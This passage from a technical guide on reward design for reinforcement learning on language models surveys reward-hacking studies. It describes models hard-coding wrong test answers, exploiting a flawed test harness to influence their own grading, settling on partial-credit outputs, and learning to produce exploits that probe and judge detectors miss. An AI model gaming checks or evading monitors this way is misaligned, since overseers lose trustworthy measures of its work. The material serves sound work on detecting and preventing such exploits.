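| Corrupting the final check | Training reward rises but scores on separate tests don't | Isolate the check from the output |

A single "hacking rate" would hide these differences, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in evaluating language models, warns against pooling distinct mechanisms into one figure. It cites a tool-use benchmark that found exploits in 0.6% of cases for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero, a version trained with reinforcement learning. This 23-fold difference comes from one benchmark and one family of models, and the survey doesn't infer a general effect from it.

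### Settling on a safe middle level

This exploit can occur even when every check works correctly. The policy finds an output that reliably earns partial credit and stops taking the risks that full credit requires, as the break-even formula predicts. This can be hard to see from the average reward. On the doubling ladder, an average of 0.5 could mean that half of the programs are correct and half don't parse, or that every program prints n + 2. Counting the rollouts at each level distinguishes the two cases.

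Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, built a medical chat task with this weakness. Each question includes the patient's suspected diagnosis, which is right half the time. The model, Qwen3-4B, earned 1 for agreeing with a physician's reference answer and 0.5 for agreeing with a patient who was wrong. A model that always agreed with the patient would average about 0.75 while being right on only half the questions. A model that ignored the patient's suggestion would have to be right about 75% of the time to earn as much, assuming its wrong answers earned nothing.

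Overall accuracy would stay near 50%, which might look like slow learning. Accuracy would be close to 100% when the patient was right and close to zero when the patient was wrong, so splitting the results this way would reveal the exploit. Lowering the middle reward to 0.1 would reduce the average reward for always agreeing to 0.55.

### Passing a check without doing the work

A check usually looks for a consequence of good work, and the policy may find an easier way to produce that consequence. The tool-calling model did this by sending most queries to a few reliable tools. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026), models trained with reinforcement learning met the verifier's criteria on logical reasoning tasks while avoiding the reasoning those tasks were meant to require. The paper distinguishes this from tampering with the test environment. Isolating the verifier more strongly wouldn't help,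 because the answer itself exploits an assumption built into the verifier about what counts as correct.

When writing programs, models usually exploit the reward by fitting the tests they can see. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Online and Offline RL*, trained models to write a program, read the result of one failed test and try again. For each training problem, they made the four easiest tests public and kept the rest hidden. The feedback came from the public tests, and the correctness part of the reward was based on the pass rate on tests.

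Chen and colleagues then inserted wrong expected outputs into some public tests. In one example, a program passed all 16 hidden tests but failed two public tests that had wrong answers. After seeing one of these failures, the model changed its program to satisfy the wrong test, and the new program passed only one hidden test. A reward equal to the fraction of hidden tests passed would fall from 1 to 0.06, whereas a reward for fixing the reported failure would encourage the change. They found such behaviour in both open and proprietary models, which sometimes hard-coded the wrong answers. Adding trajectories with misleading feedback to the training data made their own models more robust.

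Even when the prompt omits a test, if that test contributes to the reward, training favours any program that passes it, including one that passes by luck. The designer therefore needs a separate set of tests that never affects the reward to measure whether the policy is improving.

### Scoring worthless outputs before training

Many shortcuts are visible before training starts, because a worthless output already earns a good score. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) turns this into a rule for evaluation metrics. If f is the metric, a_∅ an agent that does nothing and a_ref a reference agent, the metric is acceptable only if

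$$f(a_\varnothing) + \varepsilon \le f(a_{\text{ref}})$$

for some margin ε above zero. The paper applied the rule to agents that move database code from Oracle to PostgreSQL, and an empty migration outscored the real agent on every headline metric published up to that point. One metric compared the outputs of the old and new code and gave full marks when both were empty. The old code produced no output on 11 of the first 20 examples, so an empty migration would match it perfectly on more than half of them.

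The same problem affects established benchmarks such as τ-bench, in which an agent handles customer requests and the grader checks the final state of a database. Some requests should be refused, which leaves the database unchanged. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that returns immediately passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. If used for training, this grader would reward inaction on every refusal task that doesn't require a reply.

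The SecureCodeRL reward of Sijwali and Saha is simple enough to audit by hand: 0.6F + 0.4S, where F is the score on the correctness ladder and S is the security score. The table compares this reward with two repairs on a problem with ten tests. One repair withholds the security term until a program passes at least one test, and the other withholds it until the program passes all ten. S is set to 1, as in the pilot, in every row except the last.

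| Output | F | Original reward | Security after one test | Security after all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't parse | 0 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| Parses but crashes | 0.2 | 0.52 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Empty program that runs | 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Prints a wrong constant | 0.6 | 0.76 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Prints a constant that passes one test | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| Correct, no security warnings | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
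| Correct, half marks for security | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Under the original reward, an empty program earns 0.64 and a program that prints a wrong constant earns 0.76. The wrong constant therefore scores within 0.04 of a correct program with half marks for security. It also earns the same as a program that doubles the number correctly but prints "Result:" before the answer. Sijwali and Saha list this formatting mistake as a typical failure.

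Either gate lowers the empty program's reward to 0.24 and the wrong constant's to 0.36. But if the gate requires only one passed test, a constant that matches one answer earns 0.78 instead of 0.36, and such a constant is easy to find on problems with yes-or-no answers. Requiring all ten tests prevents this. It also widens the gap between a wrong constant and a clean, correct program from 0.24 to 0.64, which lowers the break-even chance of success from 50% to 27% if failed attempts crash.

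The stricter gate has a cost, because a policy that never passes all the tests gets no reward for avoiding risky code.

Neither gate changes the ladder, so a program that prints a constant still earns more than a serious attempt that crashes. A better check for the "prints something" level would run the program on two inputs with different correct answers and give credit only if the outputs differ. This excludes constants and empty programs, but a program that prints its input would still pass, so the designer should add that program to the audit too. Hu and colleagues' 14 gaming probes for command-line tasks are a larger version of the same idea.

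### Repeatable bonuses

If a policy can collect a bonus more than once, the bonus may become worth more than the task. Wong and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to write short biographies, with separate rewards for the number of facts, the proportion that were true and the quality of the writing. The model could gain by inventing facts. Adding ten invented facts to a biography with ten true ones doubles the count but only halves the proportion. A reward equal to the number of true facts minus the number of false ones would instead fall from ten to zero, provided that the verifier can tell them apart.

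Longer rollouts can also give the policy more chances to earn reward. *T1* (2026) trains an agent on long command-line tasks, rewards it for the number of tests passed, and warns that this can encourage it to prolong its work just to pass more tests. It therefore monitors the number of turns and removes exploitable tasks from the training pool. It also divides the number of passed tests by a fixed constant instead of the highest count in the batch. With the batch maximum, one rollout that passed 200 tests would shrink every other reward to a tenth of what it would be in a batch where the maximum was 20.

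A small course project at Stanford shows how a policy can collect bonuses in ways that hurt its performance on the task. Two students trained a controller with about 7,000 parameters to direct a frozen language model in repairing short Python programs. At each step, the controller chose one of eight actions, including requesting an edit, generating a test, running the tests and ending the episode. An episode could last 20 steps.

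The students compared three rewards. A sparse reward gave 1 if the controller terminated with all available tests passing. A cost-aware reward subtracted small amounts for the tokens and test runs used. A dense reward added eight terms to the sparse one to encourage careful checking. They trained five controllers with each reward, using different random seeds.

| Reward | Held-out problems solved | Steps spent running tests | Steps spent terminating | Average steps |
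|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 73.6% | about 9% | 15% | 6.4 |
| Cost-aware | 78.2% | 8% | 19% | 5.2 |
| Dense | 0.0% | 31% | 4% | 14.5 |

*Success rates are interquartile means over five seeds; the other columns come from late training.*

All five controllers trained with the dense reward ended up solving 0.0% of problems, while choosing actions at random solved 48.3%. Four of them had first learned to repair programs, solving 80–90% of a ten-problem check after nine updates, but three of these fell to zero by update 19 and the other by update 29. The fifth never solved a problem.

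The bonuses for tests help to explain why. A new valid test earned 0.05, and a test that caught an existing bug earned another 0.10. If a test could earn both, seven such tests would earn 1.05, more than the reward of 1 for a successful repair, and the policy would have to leave the bug in place to earn it. Reducing the number of failing tests also earned 0.05 per test, but the students list no penalty for increasing it. A policy could therefore earn the same credit again by breaking the program and then restoring it.

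The students had already limited the bonus for running tests to once after each edit, but the collapse still happened. At 0.02 per edit, this bonus is too small to explain the behaviour by itself. They didn't remove the reward terms one at a time, so the contribution of each is unknown.

The longer episodes follow from the lower rate of terminating, so they are not separate evidence of gaming. If a controller terminates with probability 0.19 at every step, an episode averages 5.2 steps. At 0.04, it averages about 14, and more than half of the episodes would end before the limit, which makes a success rate of exactly zero surprising. The final evaluation appears to have removed the randomness from the controller's choices. A controller that always takes its most likely action might never terminate, so the zero may overstate the loss of the ability to repair programs.

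The project had only 29 evaluation problems, about 4,000 training steps per controller and one set of bonuses. The evaluation problems were also used to check progress during training. Even the best controller did no better than a single request to the language model, which solved 79.3% of the problems. The result is therefore weak evidence about dense rewards in general, but the shift from terminating to testing is easy to see because every action has a name.

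To prevent such exploits, *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) recommends making credit for steps depend on whether the task succeeds. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, advises using step rewards only as shaping and rewarding secondary aims only when the code is correct. A policy that rarely succeeds may still need credit that doesn't depend on success at first. In that case, rewarding net progress or one-time milestones is safer than giving repeatable bonuses.

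### Ending early or never

The same kind of step reward can make responses longer or shorter, depending on how the algorithm adds it up. *Stop Summation* (2025) describes training with a process reward model, a learned model that scores each reasoning step. When the algorithm summed these scores, the policy produced more high-scoring "thinking" steps and fewer steps that worked towards a solution. In other runs, it learned to put everything into one enormous step, or to reply with nothing or an irrelevant phrase such as "Thank you."

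The paper attributes the single enormous step to the baseline, which the algorithm subtracted at every step. Suppose two responses each have step scores that add up to 0.6, and the baseline is 0.2 per step. After subtraction, a response with one step totals 0.4, while a response with six steps totals −0.6. The policy can therefore raise its total just by removing line breaks. A falling step count can look like shorter responses, so the logs should also record the number of tokens. The paper solves the problem by basing credit on the lowest step score instead of the sum, so extra high-scoring steps can't compensate for a bad one.

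Agents can also keep working without finishing. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model to edit film trailers. The outcome reward scored the finished edit. A separate model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave each turn a process score, which training added to that turn's advantage with a weight of 0.5.

At first, rewarding the process score improved the agent's tool use and encouraged it to inspect the footage. Later, the agent reasoned at excessive length and made redundant tool calls. Its process score kept rising while its completion rate and outcome score fell. Logging only the sum of the process and outcome scores could have hidden this divergence.

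Zhao and colleagues also trained a version in which the weight of the process score fell to zero between updates 20 and 30 of 50. The table shows average scores on tasks from films not used in training. Fine Cut, the longest of the four task types, involves adding sound and transitions.

| Training | All tasks | Fine Cut |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.284 | 0.152 |
| Outcome reward only | 0.413 | 0.201 |
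| Process score with a fixed weight | – | 0.239 |
| Process score with a falling weight | 0.447 | 0.293 |

On Fine Cut, the process score helped even when its weight stayed fixed, but on the other three task types the fixed weight did worse than the outcome reward alone. The comparison includes only 26 Fine Cut tasks, but it suggests that an exploitable step reward can still be useful for part of a run.

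### Corrupting the final check

The most serious exploits compromise the check that determines whether the task is complete. A policy can then get full credit without a correct output, even under a strict binary reward.

Sometimes the grader fails without any interference. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes an agent that read a chapter it had to summarise and then stopped. The grading software marked its empty submission as invalid but still gave it a perfect score. The paper attributes this to the scoring code, not to an attempt to cheat. In another case, an agent that had to write a program to compete in a programming game noticed that each opponent stayed the same for 100 rounds and that some memory carried over between rounds. It wrote a program that tried two prepared strategies, then kept the better one. The paper recommends changing the opponents and random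 seeds and clearing the memory between rounds.

In both cases the score is wrong, but training would make the consequences much worse because the model would learn to repeat whatever earned it. An informal benchmark tested how quickly this happens and which interventions stop it. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on 992 medium and hard programming problems using GRPO. They left a flaw in the test harness (the software that runs the tests) that let a wrong program pass by influencing its own grading. The prompt didn't mention the flaw.

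Before training, the model exploited the flaw or tried to in 0.09% of its responses. In every training run without an intervention, the model discovered the flaw within about 80 to 100 steps. After 200 steps, about 79% of responses to test problems were wrong programs that passed by exploiting the flaw. Another 14% were correct but also included an attempt to influence the grading. A success rate based on the flawed harness would have counted both groups as successes.

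### Penalties, screening and changed prompts

The researchers compared three interventions, with three training runs for each version. A penalty subtracted 3 points, the full reward for passing the tests, from any response that a detector flagged as an exploit. Screening left flagged responses out of the update. During training, inoculation prompting added an instruction encouraging the model to pass the tests by any means or to look for loopholes, then removed it for the evaluation. The researchers hoped the model would associate the exploit with the instruction and behave normally without it.

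With a perfect detector, the penalty reduced exploitation to about 0%, and screening reduced it to 0.9%. Models trained with either method also solved more problems than a model trained without the flaw, which the researchers couldn't fully explain. With less accurate detectors, the penalty was more reliable. Across all detectors, exploitation rose above 20% in four screening runs but only one penalty run.

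Screening is weaker because it removes detected exploits without penalizing them. Exploits that the detector misses keep their full reward and make up a growing share of the remaining rollouts. Suppose 80% of rollouts exploit the flaw, 5% solve the problem and 15% fail, and the detector is right 90% of the time. Screening removes 74% of the rollouts. Of the remaining rollouts that earned the reward for passing, 64% are exploits. One reported run showed a similar pattern, where the detector removed more than half of the batch and the exploits it missed then became dominant.

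Penalties have a different drawback, because a detector that makes mistakes also penalizes honest solutions. At the same detector accuracy, models trained with screening solved 2.3 percentage points more of the problems than models trained with penalties (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 4.3).

Inoculation prompting gave only partial protection. Some runs showed little exploitation once the instruction was removed, while others had learned the exploit almost completely. The instruction that protected best also reduced programming ability the most.

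### How large a penalty must be

The failed penalty run used a detector with 90% accuracy, which the researchers simulated by flipping a tenth of the correct labels at random. Whether such a penalty is large enough depends on how often an honest attempt succeeds. Let F be the reward for passing, p the chance that an honest attempt passes and k the penalty. If the detector flags a share r of exploits and a share f of honest attempts, an exploit earns F − kr on average and an honest attempt earns pF − kf. The honest attempt earns more only if

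$$k > \frac{F(1-p)}{r-f}$$

The table applies this to the benchmark's reward of 3 for passing and a detector that flags 90% of exploits and 10% of honest attempts. (The benchmark's separate reward of 0.5 for correct formatting goes to nearly every response, so it cancels out.)

| Chance that an honest attempt passes | Smallest sufficient penalty |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.75 |
| 20% | 3.00 |
| 35% | 2.44 |
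| 60% | 1.50 |

The model solved about 20% of the training problems before training, so the penalty of 3 was right at the minimum needed to deter exploits. On harder problems it was too small. The researchers suggest a penalty of 4, which is enough at any success rate with this detector but would punish honest attempts more heavily when the detector flags them by mistake. If a detector flags exploits and honest attempts equally often, no penalty is large enough.

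The formula also assumes that the detector's accuracy stays constant during training. Wong and colleagues tested this in a larger follow-up with the same kind of flaw, ten seeds per version and up to 400 training steps. They used two practical detectors: a probe (a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations) and a language model that judged each response. With a simple penalty from either detector, most runs still ended up exploiting the flaw. Models learned to produce exploits that the detectors missed.

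This is less encouraging than the earlier benchmark, in which a probe combined with a penalty prevented exploitation in all three runs. The earlier probe was trained on examples of the exploits it had to detect, whereas Wong and colleagues trained their standard probe on other kinds of data. When they trained a probe on examples from their own runs, it suppressed the exploit much better. Designers can therefore build a stronger detector for an exploit they have already found than for one nobody has seen.

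Accuracy before training was a poor guide to which detectors would work. Simulated detectors with 70% or 90% accuracy matched or outperformed practical detectors that were at least as accurate before training. The simulated detectors made random mistakes, so the model had no pattern to learn.

Easier training problems also reduced exploitation, both with and without a detector. Group normalisation may be one reason. If one exploit in a group of 16 rollouts earns the reward for passing and the other 15 rollouts fail, the exploit's advantage is +3.87. If 12 of the other 15 are correct, its advantage is only +0.48, and each correct program gets the same advantage.

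Fixing the harness is still better than detecting exploits. The tests and grading code should run in a separate process that the output can't change, and an invalid submission should always score zero. Detectors are more useful for flaws the designer can't remove, such as a judge's preference for agreeable answers.

### A checklist for the designer

1. Score worthless outputs before training. For programs, these should include an empty file, a constant, a copy of the input and code that crashes at once. Agents need equivalents, such as doing nothing, submitting immediately and repeating one action until the limit. None should earn close to what a serious attempt earns, and none should pass the final check.

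2. Log every level and every bonus separately. The record should show the share of rollouts that stop at each level, the average from each part of the reward, and the number of tokens, turns and tool calls. Comparing these with the rate of full success can reveal a shift that the total reward hides. Several seeds are necessary, because the same reward can lead to an exploit in one run and not in another.

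3. Keep some tests out of the reward. They should run in a separate harness, so that one flaw can't affect both scores, and the designer should check a sample of their expected answers by hand. If the training reward rises for many steps while this score stays flat, the designer should stop the run and look for the reason.

4. Read high-reward failures, meaning outputs that score well in training but fail the separate tests. In the small experiment that *Linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* describes, a model learned to copy a number from the prompt. A probe detected this almost perfectly, but anyone who read the output could see it immediately. If an exploit accounts for 5% of the high-reward outputs, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one. After repairing the flaw, the designer should restart from a checkpoint saved before the exploit appeared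 and score the examples again with the new reward.

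## When further training lowers quality, and when to withdraw the extra rewards

A reward that helps a model early in training can harm it later, even if the reward never changes. Once the policy has learned most of what it can from the reward, the remaining ways to raise the score often leave the output no better or make it worse. The designer can then stop the run, limit how far the policy moves, or withdraw the extra reward and continue training on correctness alone.

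### The over-optimisation curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the best-known measurements of this decline in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They trained language models against reward models, which predict which of two answers people would prefer. Asking people to rate every checkpoint would have been expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled the training data for smaller proxy reward models and gave each policy its "true" score.

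During training, the proxy score kept rising while the true score rose, peaked and fell. Gao and colleagues plotted the true score against the distance d from the starting policy, defined as the square root of the KL divergence. Under reinforcement learning, the gain in true score closely followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where α and β are constants fitted to each proxy model. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1). The gain disappears entirely at e times that distance, or about 2.7 times as far. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.5, the true score peaks at a KL divergence of 7.4 and returns to its starting value at 55. Larger proxy models and more training data for them reduced the decline.

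A learned reward model is most accurate on outputs like those it trained on, so its errors tend to grow as the policy moves away from them. It also gives almost every output a slightly different score, so the policy can keep finding higher scores. By contrast, a ladder based on fixed rules gives an output the same score throughout training and cannot score it above full credit. The program that prints n + 2 passes one of the three doubling tests however far the policy has moved. Distance from the starting policy is therefore a poor guide to how badly a ladder will mislead training. The wrong outputs the verifier accepts, and how often the policy already produces them, matter more.

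### When the verifier accepts wrong answers

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) tested this with a deliberately weak verifier in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which come from automatic checks). Each prompt gives a rule for replacing the digits 1 and 2 with pairs of digits, then six digits to convert. If 1 becomes 21 and 2 becomes 12, the input 121122 becomes 211221211212. An answer is correct only if all 12 digits are right, but the verifier checks only the last two.

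Every prompt also includes a hint that ends in the right two digits but has at least one mistake in the first ten. A model that copies the hint passes the verifier with a wrong answer, which Moya and colleagues call a hack.

They prepared the starting checkpoints so that hacks were already common. They first trained Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model, on correct solutions, then added examples that copied the hint. The final 80 supervised updates used a mixture of 30% correct solutions, 30% copied hints and 40% answers that the verifier would reject. From this checkpoint, they ran GRPO for 20 rounds and repeated this with five random seeds. Each round used two prompts, with eight responses per prompt. A second checkpoint used 40% correct solutions, 40% copied hints and 20% answers that the verifier would reject.

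| Training | Accepted by the verifier | Correct | Accepted but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First checkpoint | 69.5% | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| After GRPO | 99.4% | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| Second checkpoint | 80.5% | 31.2% | 49.2% |
| After GRPO | 98.8% | 0.5% | 98.3% |

*Results on 32 test prompts with four responses each. GRPO rows are averages over five seeds.*

Acceptance rose and correctness fell in all five runs from the first checkpoint. If p is the share of answers that the verifier accepts and q is the share of accepted answers that are wrong, correctness is p(1 − q). It falls when

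$$p\,\dot q > (1-q)\,\dot p$$

where the dots denote rates of change. In the first experiment, the rise in acceptance alone would have increased correctness from 30.5% to about 44%. But q rose from 56% to 98%, which outweighed that gain.

The verifier gives hacks and correct answers the same reward, so the reward alone does not explain why hacks would become more common than correct answers. Moya and colleagues give a simplified example with one correct answer, one hack and one rejected answer. Under an exact policy gradient, the logarithm of the ratio of hacks to correct answers grows at the rate (1 − p)(p_H − p_G), where p_H and p_G are the probabilities of the hack and the correct answer. Whichever is more common at the start therefore becomes even more common relative to the other. Copying a hint is also the same operation in every prompt, which may make it easier to reinforce than six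 separate replacements.

Accepted errors don't always lead to a decline. In smaller simulations by Moya and colleagues, a policy chose from fixed lists of responses. When 10% of the accepted responses were wrong at the start, correctness rose throughout the recorded period. At 30% it rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout. These percentages are not general thresholds, because the outcome also depended on how the responses' features overlapped.

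The language-model result shows how GRPO can amplify an exploit the policy already uses, but not how often a model will discover one during training. Supervised training had taught the model the exploit, the exploit was available in every prompt, and the GRPO run had no KL penalty. The size of the decline is therefore weak evidence of what would happen in ordinary training. But quality can decline without such preparation. In the earlier benchmark with a flawed test harness, the model learned to exploit a flaw it had almost never used before training.

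### Why the training logs can't locate the peak

Moya and colleagues prove that verifier data in the training logs can't guarantee that a designer will detect the decline. If two cases have the same policy, prompts and verifier, their samples, rewards and gradients have the same distribution, even if everything the verifier accepts is correct in one case and some of it is wrong in the other. Any alarm calculated from these data is therefore equally likely to go off in both cases.

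The proof covers alarms that use no other information about correctness. A designer can get such information by reading the answers or running hidden tests. Moya and colleagues showed that even a small amount can be enough to correct the training. They revealed whether some of the accepted answers were actually correct, used these labels to estimate which change to the model would make hacks more likely, and moved the model in the opposite direction after each GRPO update. Their full method also adjusts this correction so that, to a first approximation, it doesn't change the acceptance rate.

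The model reached 95.2% correctness with labels for a quarter of the accepted answers, an average of 72 per run. Labelling every accepted answer took about 293 labels and raised correctness to 97.2%. The simpler version without the adjustment reached 98.4% with full labelling, although its correctness rose more slowly at first. The labels were always accurate in this task, but accuracy would be harder to ensure for long programs or subjective work.

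### A process reward that helped and then hurt

Zhao and colleagues found the same kind of decline in a video-editing experiment with an extra reward for each step. They trained Qwen3.5-9B for 50 updates on 716 tasks and tested it on 81 tasks from six other films. The agent had to choose shots for a trailer (Content Selection), put them in order (Narrative Sequencing), trim them (Rough Cut), or add sound and transitions (Fine Cut). It had up to 100 turns per attempt.

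For the process reward, the judge model scored each turn three times, giving +1 for verified progress, 0 for routine work and −1 for errors. Training averaged the three scores, normalised the average against other attempts at the same task at the same turn number, and added the resulting advantage to the outcome advantage with a weight λ of 0.5.

Keeping λ fixed gave the agent many more turns and tool calls, but much of its work never led to a finished edit.

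| Training | Turns | Tool calls | Images inspected | Truncated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.7 | 61.4 | 32.2 | 1.5% |
| Outcome reward only | 45.1 | 52.2 | 84.2 | 0.3% |
| Fixed process reward | 82.4 | 165.8 | 143.6 | 44.1% |
| Faded process reward | 56.9 | 99.5 | 129.8 | 6.2% |

*Averages per attempt on the test tasks.*

The scoring rules may explain why the agent kept inspecting footage. New task-relevant information earns +1, while a routine file operation earns 0. Suppose seven of eight attempts inspect useful footage on a given turn and the eighth writes its answer file. If the judge scores writing the file as routine, the process advantage is about +0.35 for each inspection and −2.47 for writing the answer. The weight of 0.5 reduces these to +0.18 and −1.24, but the reward still discourages the step the agent must take to finish. This explanation is plausible but untested, and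 the judge could instead count the answer as real progress.

Zhao and colleagues then gradually reduced λ to zero between updates 20 and 30, leaving 20 updates with only the outcome reward. The next table shows the scores by task type.

| Training | Content Selection | Narrative Sequencing | Rough Cut | Fine Cut | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.657 | 0.303 | 0.205 | 0.152 | 0.284 |
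| Outcome reward only | 0.821 | 0.500 | 0.356 | 0.201 | 0.413 |
| Fixed process reward | 0.482 | about 0.46 | 0.276 | 0.239 | 0.334 |
| Faded process reward | 0.804 | 0.552 | 0.348 | 0.293 | 0.447 |

*The fixed-reward score for Narrative Sequencing is a calculation from the other scores in its row.*

On Content Selection, training with the fixed process reward made the agent worse. It scored 0.482, about the same as it would have by selecting every available shot (0.478).

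Fading the process reward raised the overall score by 0.034 over the outcome reward alone. Weighted by the number of tasks, Fine Cut contributed about 0.030 and Narrative Sequencing about 0.010, while small losses on the other two task types subtracted just over 0.005. Fine Cut attempts are long and mix good and bad turns more than the others. In the untrained model's attempts, the judge rated 17% of Fine Cut turns as positive and 36% as negative, while at least 43% of turns were positive in every other task type. An outcome reward gives every turn in an attempt the same advantage, so feedback on individual turns can add more information in Fine Cut.

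The evidence for fading is promising but thin. Zhao and colleagues trained each version only once, and their four test repetitions measure variation between the agent's attempts, not between training runs. They chose the fading period after seeing the fixed reward fail, and they tested no other period. They started the faded run from the fixed run's checkpoint at update 20. The Fine Cut score comes entirely from a Gemini model, and a different Gemini model supplied the process scores, so the gain could partly reflect scoring tendencies the two models share. Content Selection and Narrative Sequencing, the task types scored entirely by rules, show one small loss and one modest gain.

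### Withdrawing credit on a schedule

The simplest schedule switches from partial credit to a binary reward at a chosen step, as Sun and colleagues did on the Manufactoria puzzles. Zhao and colleagues used a gradual version. For update u between 20 and 30, the weight was

$$\lambda(u) = 0.5\left(1 - \frac{u-20}{10}\right)^3$$

The weight falls quickly at first, from 0.5 at update 20 to 0.36 at update 21 and 0.06 at update 25, so most of the process reward is gone by the middle of the period.

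Whether a gradual schedule works as intended depends on where the designer applies the weight. Zhao and colleagues normalised the outcome and process scores separately, then multiplied the process advantage by λ, so reducing λ reduced the process reward's influence in every group. If a designer instead adds λ times the partial credit to the correctness reward and normalises the total, dividing by the standard deviation cancels λ in any group with no correct output, just as it cancels the size of a small bonus. The partial credit then keeps its full influence on the hardest tasks until λ reaches zero, when it disappears at once. Designers can avoid this by multiplying the process advantage by λ or by using a method that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

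How well a schedule based on the number of updates works depends on how fast the model learns. A schedule that suits one model may withdraw the credit too soon for a weaker one and too late for a stronger one.

### Withdrawing credit at a success rate

An alternative is to withdraw partial credit once correct outputs are common enough for the binary reward to work. If each of G rollouts succeeds with probability p, half of the groups will contain at least one success when

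$$p = 1 - 2^{-1/G}$$

This is 8.3% for groups of eight and 4.2% for groups of 16. These figures assume that all tasks are equally hard. In a real training set, a few easy tasks can account for most of the successes, so the designer should count the groups that contain both correct and wrong outputs.

Similarly, the supervised warm-up described earlier stops once more than 10% of outputs earn full reward. No experiment has compared triggers for withdrawing partial credit, so a threshold of half the groups is only a reasonable starting point.

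A trigger of this kind may never fire. It would not have fired on the Manufactoria puzzles, where switching to a binary reward worked even though almost no rollouts had passed every test beforehand. The designer should therefore also switch, at least as a trial, when the partial-credit score stops rising or the run reaches a set number of steps.

The trigger can also fire on false successes if the verifier accepts wrong outputs. The verifier accepted 69.5% of the answers from Moya and colleagues' first checkpoint, but fewer than half of those were correct. A trigger should use hidden tests or another measure that doesn't contribute to the reward. Averaging that measure over several updates prevents one lucky batch from ending the partial credit too soon.

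### Letting a reward saturate

Some extra rewards withdraw themselves. Suppose every output in a group now parses and so earns the same bonus C on top of its correctness reward. If the chance of a correct output is p, the average reward rises from p to p + C, while the standard deviation stays at √(p(1 − p)). The GRPO advantage of an output with correctness reward r is then

$$\frac{(r + C) - (p + C)}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \frac{r - p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

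Mahrooghi and colleagues prove that any extra reward cancels if it settles at a constant value during training. The designer can therefore leave a saturated reward level in place without harm. If the model later starts to write programs that don't parse, the level will again separate them from those that do.

A nearly saturated reward can still affect training, however. If 99% of outputs parse, about 8% of groups of eight will still contain at least one that doesn't. In a group with no correct output, a single program that doesn't parse gets an advantage of −2.65, and the other seven get +0.38. This is harmless if parsing is necessary for a correct answer, but a stylistic bonus could keep pushing the policy towards a property that has no value.

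Saturation also can't improve a policy that has converged on a mediocre output. If all eight programs print n + 2, their rewards are equal and the group provides no training signal. Saturation also won't remove a reward with no effective maximum, such as a bonus for each extra fact or tool call.

### Starting with a binary reward

One experiment with small code models reverses the usual order by starting with a binary reward and adding partial credit later. Sijwali and Saha (2026), in *Scheduled Partial-Credit RL for Reliable Code Generation with Small Language Models (WIP)*, trained DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B with a reward that gave credit for programs that parse, run and print something, and that included a check for unsafe code. They tested one program for each of 100 prompts from APPS+.

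When training began with the binary reward and then switched to partial credit, 63% of the programs parsed and 9% passed at least one test. With partial credit from the start, only 27% parsed. Using the binary reward throughout produced a worse model than supervised training alone. The earlier SecureCodeRL pilot by Sijwali and Saha did not include this comparison with a binary reward.

The gap between 63% and 27% is too large to be sampling error in the 100 prompts, but its cause is unclear. A model should learn little from a binary reward when almost no program passes, so it is surprising that starting with one helped. The abstract of this short, unfinished study doesn't state whether all versions were trained for the same amount, and extra training could explain some of the difference. The reported measures also concern the lower levels of the ladder. A program may pass one test just by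 returning a constant that happens to be right, so the results don't show that the schedule produced more correct programs.

This experiment supports trying different schedules with small models. It doesn't test withdrawing partial credit, because its schedule ends with the credit still in place.

### What a KL penalty can do

A KL penalty limits how far training moves the policy, which can slow a decline in quality. Its effect is easiest to see in the policy that would result from perfect optimisation. If π_ref is the reference policy, R the reward and β the coefficient of the penalty, a standard result gives the best policy as

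$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{ref}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

Two outputs with equal rewards therefore keep their original probability ratio. In the first experiment of Moya and colleagues, 56% of the accepted answers were hacks at the start. If that share were the same for every prompt, a perfectly optimised policy with a small KL penalty would pass the verifier almost every time and be correct about 44% of the time, far above the 2.2% that GRPO reached without a penalty. But no choice of β could lower the share of hacks below 56%, because the penalty does not distinguish correct accepted answers from wrong ones.

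With partial credit, a strong penalty can also preserve mediocre outputs. In the earlier mixture, the doubling model writes the correct program (reward 1) 1% of the time, the n + 2 program (reward 0.5) 80% of the time, and a program that doesn't parse (reward 0) 19% of the time. The best policy writes the correct program more than 99.9% of the time with β = 0.04, but less than 2% of the time with β = 1.

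Real training may not reach either of these policies. In Li and colleagues' tests with a second reward for brevity or negative answers, a weak penalty didn't prevent the collapse, and a strong one left the models little better than before training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that a KL penalty affected the true score much as stopping earlier did. It didn't raise the true score that a policy could reach at a given distance, although they warned that this might depend on the training settings.

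Moya and colleagues also prove more generally that no correction based only on the policy and the verifier can guarantee fewer hacks without risking fewer correct answers. They tested this in a neural-network simulation with a penalty on the size of the reward gradient rather than a KL penalty, and the probability of hacks still rose.

### What early stopping can do

Early stopping keeps the best checkpoint from a run and discards the later ones. It works well when quality rises before it falls, as in the simulation that started with 30% of accepted answers wrong. When half were wrong, correctness fell from the beginning, so the best checkpoint was the one before reinforcement learning, and early stopping could not produce any improvement over it.

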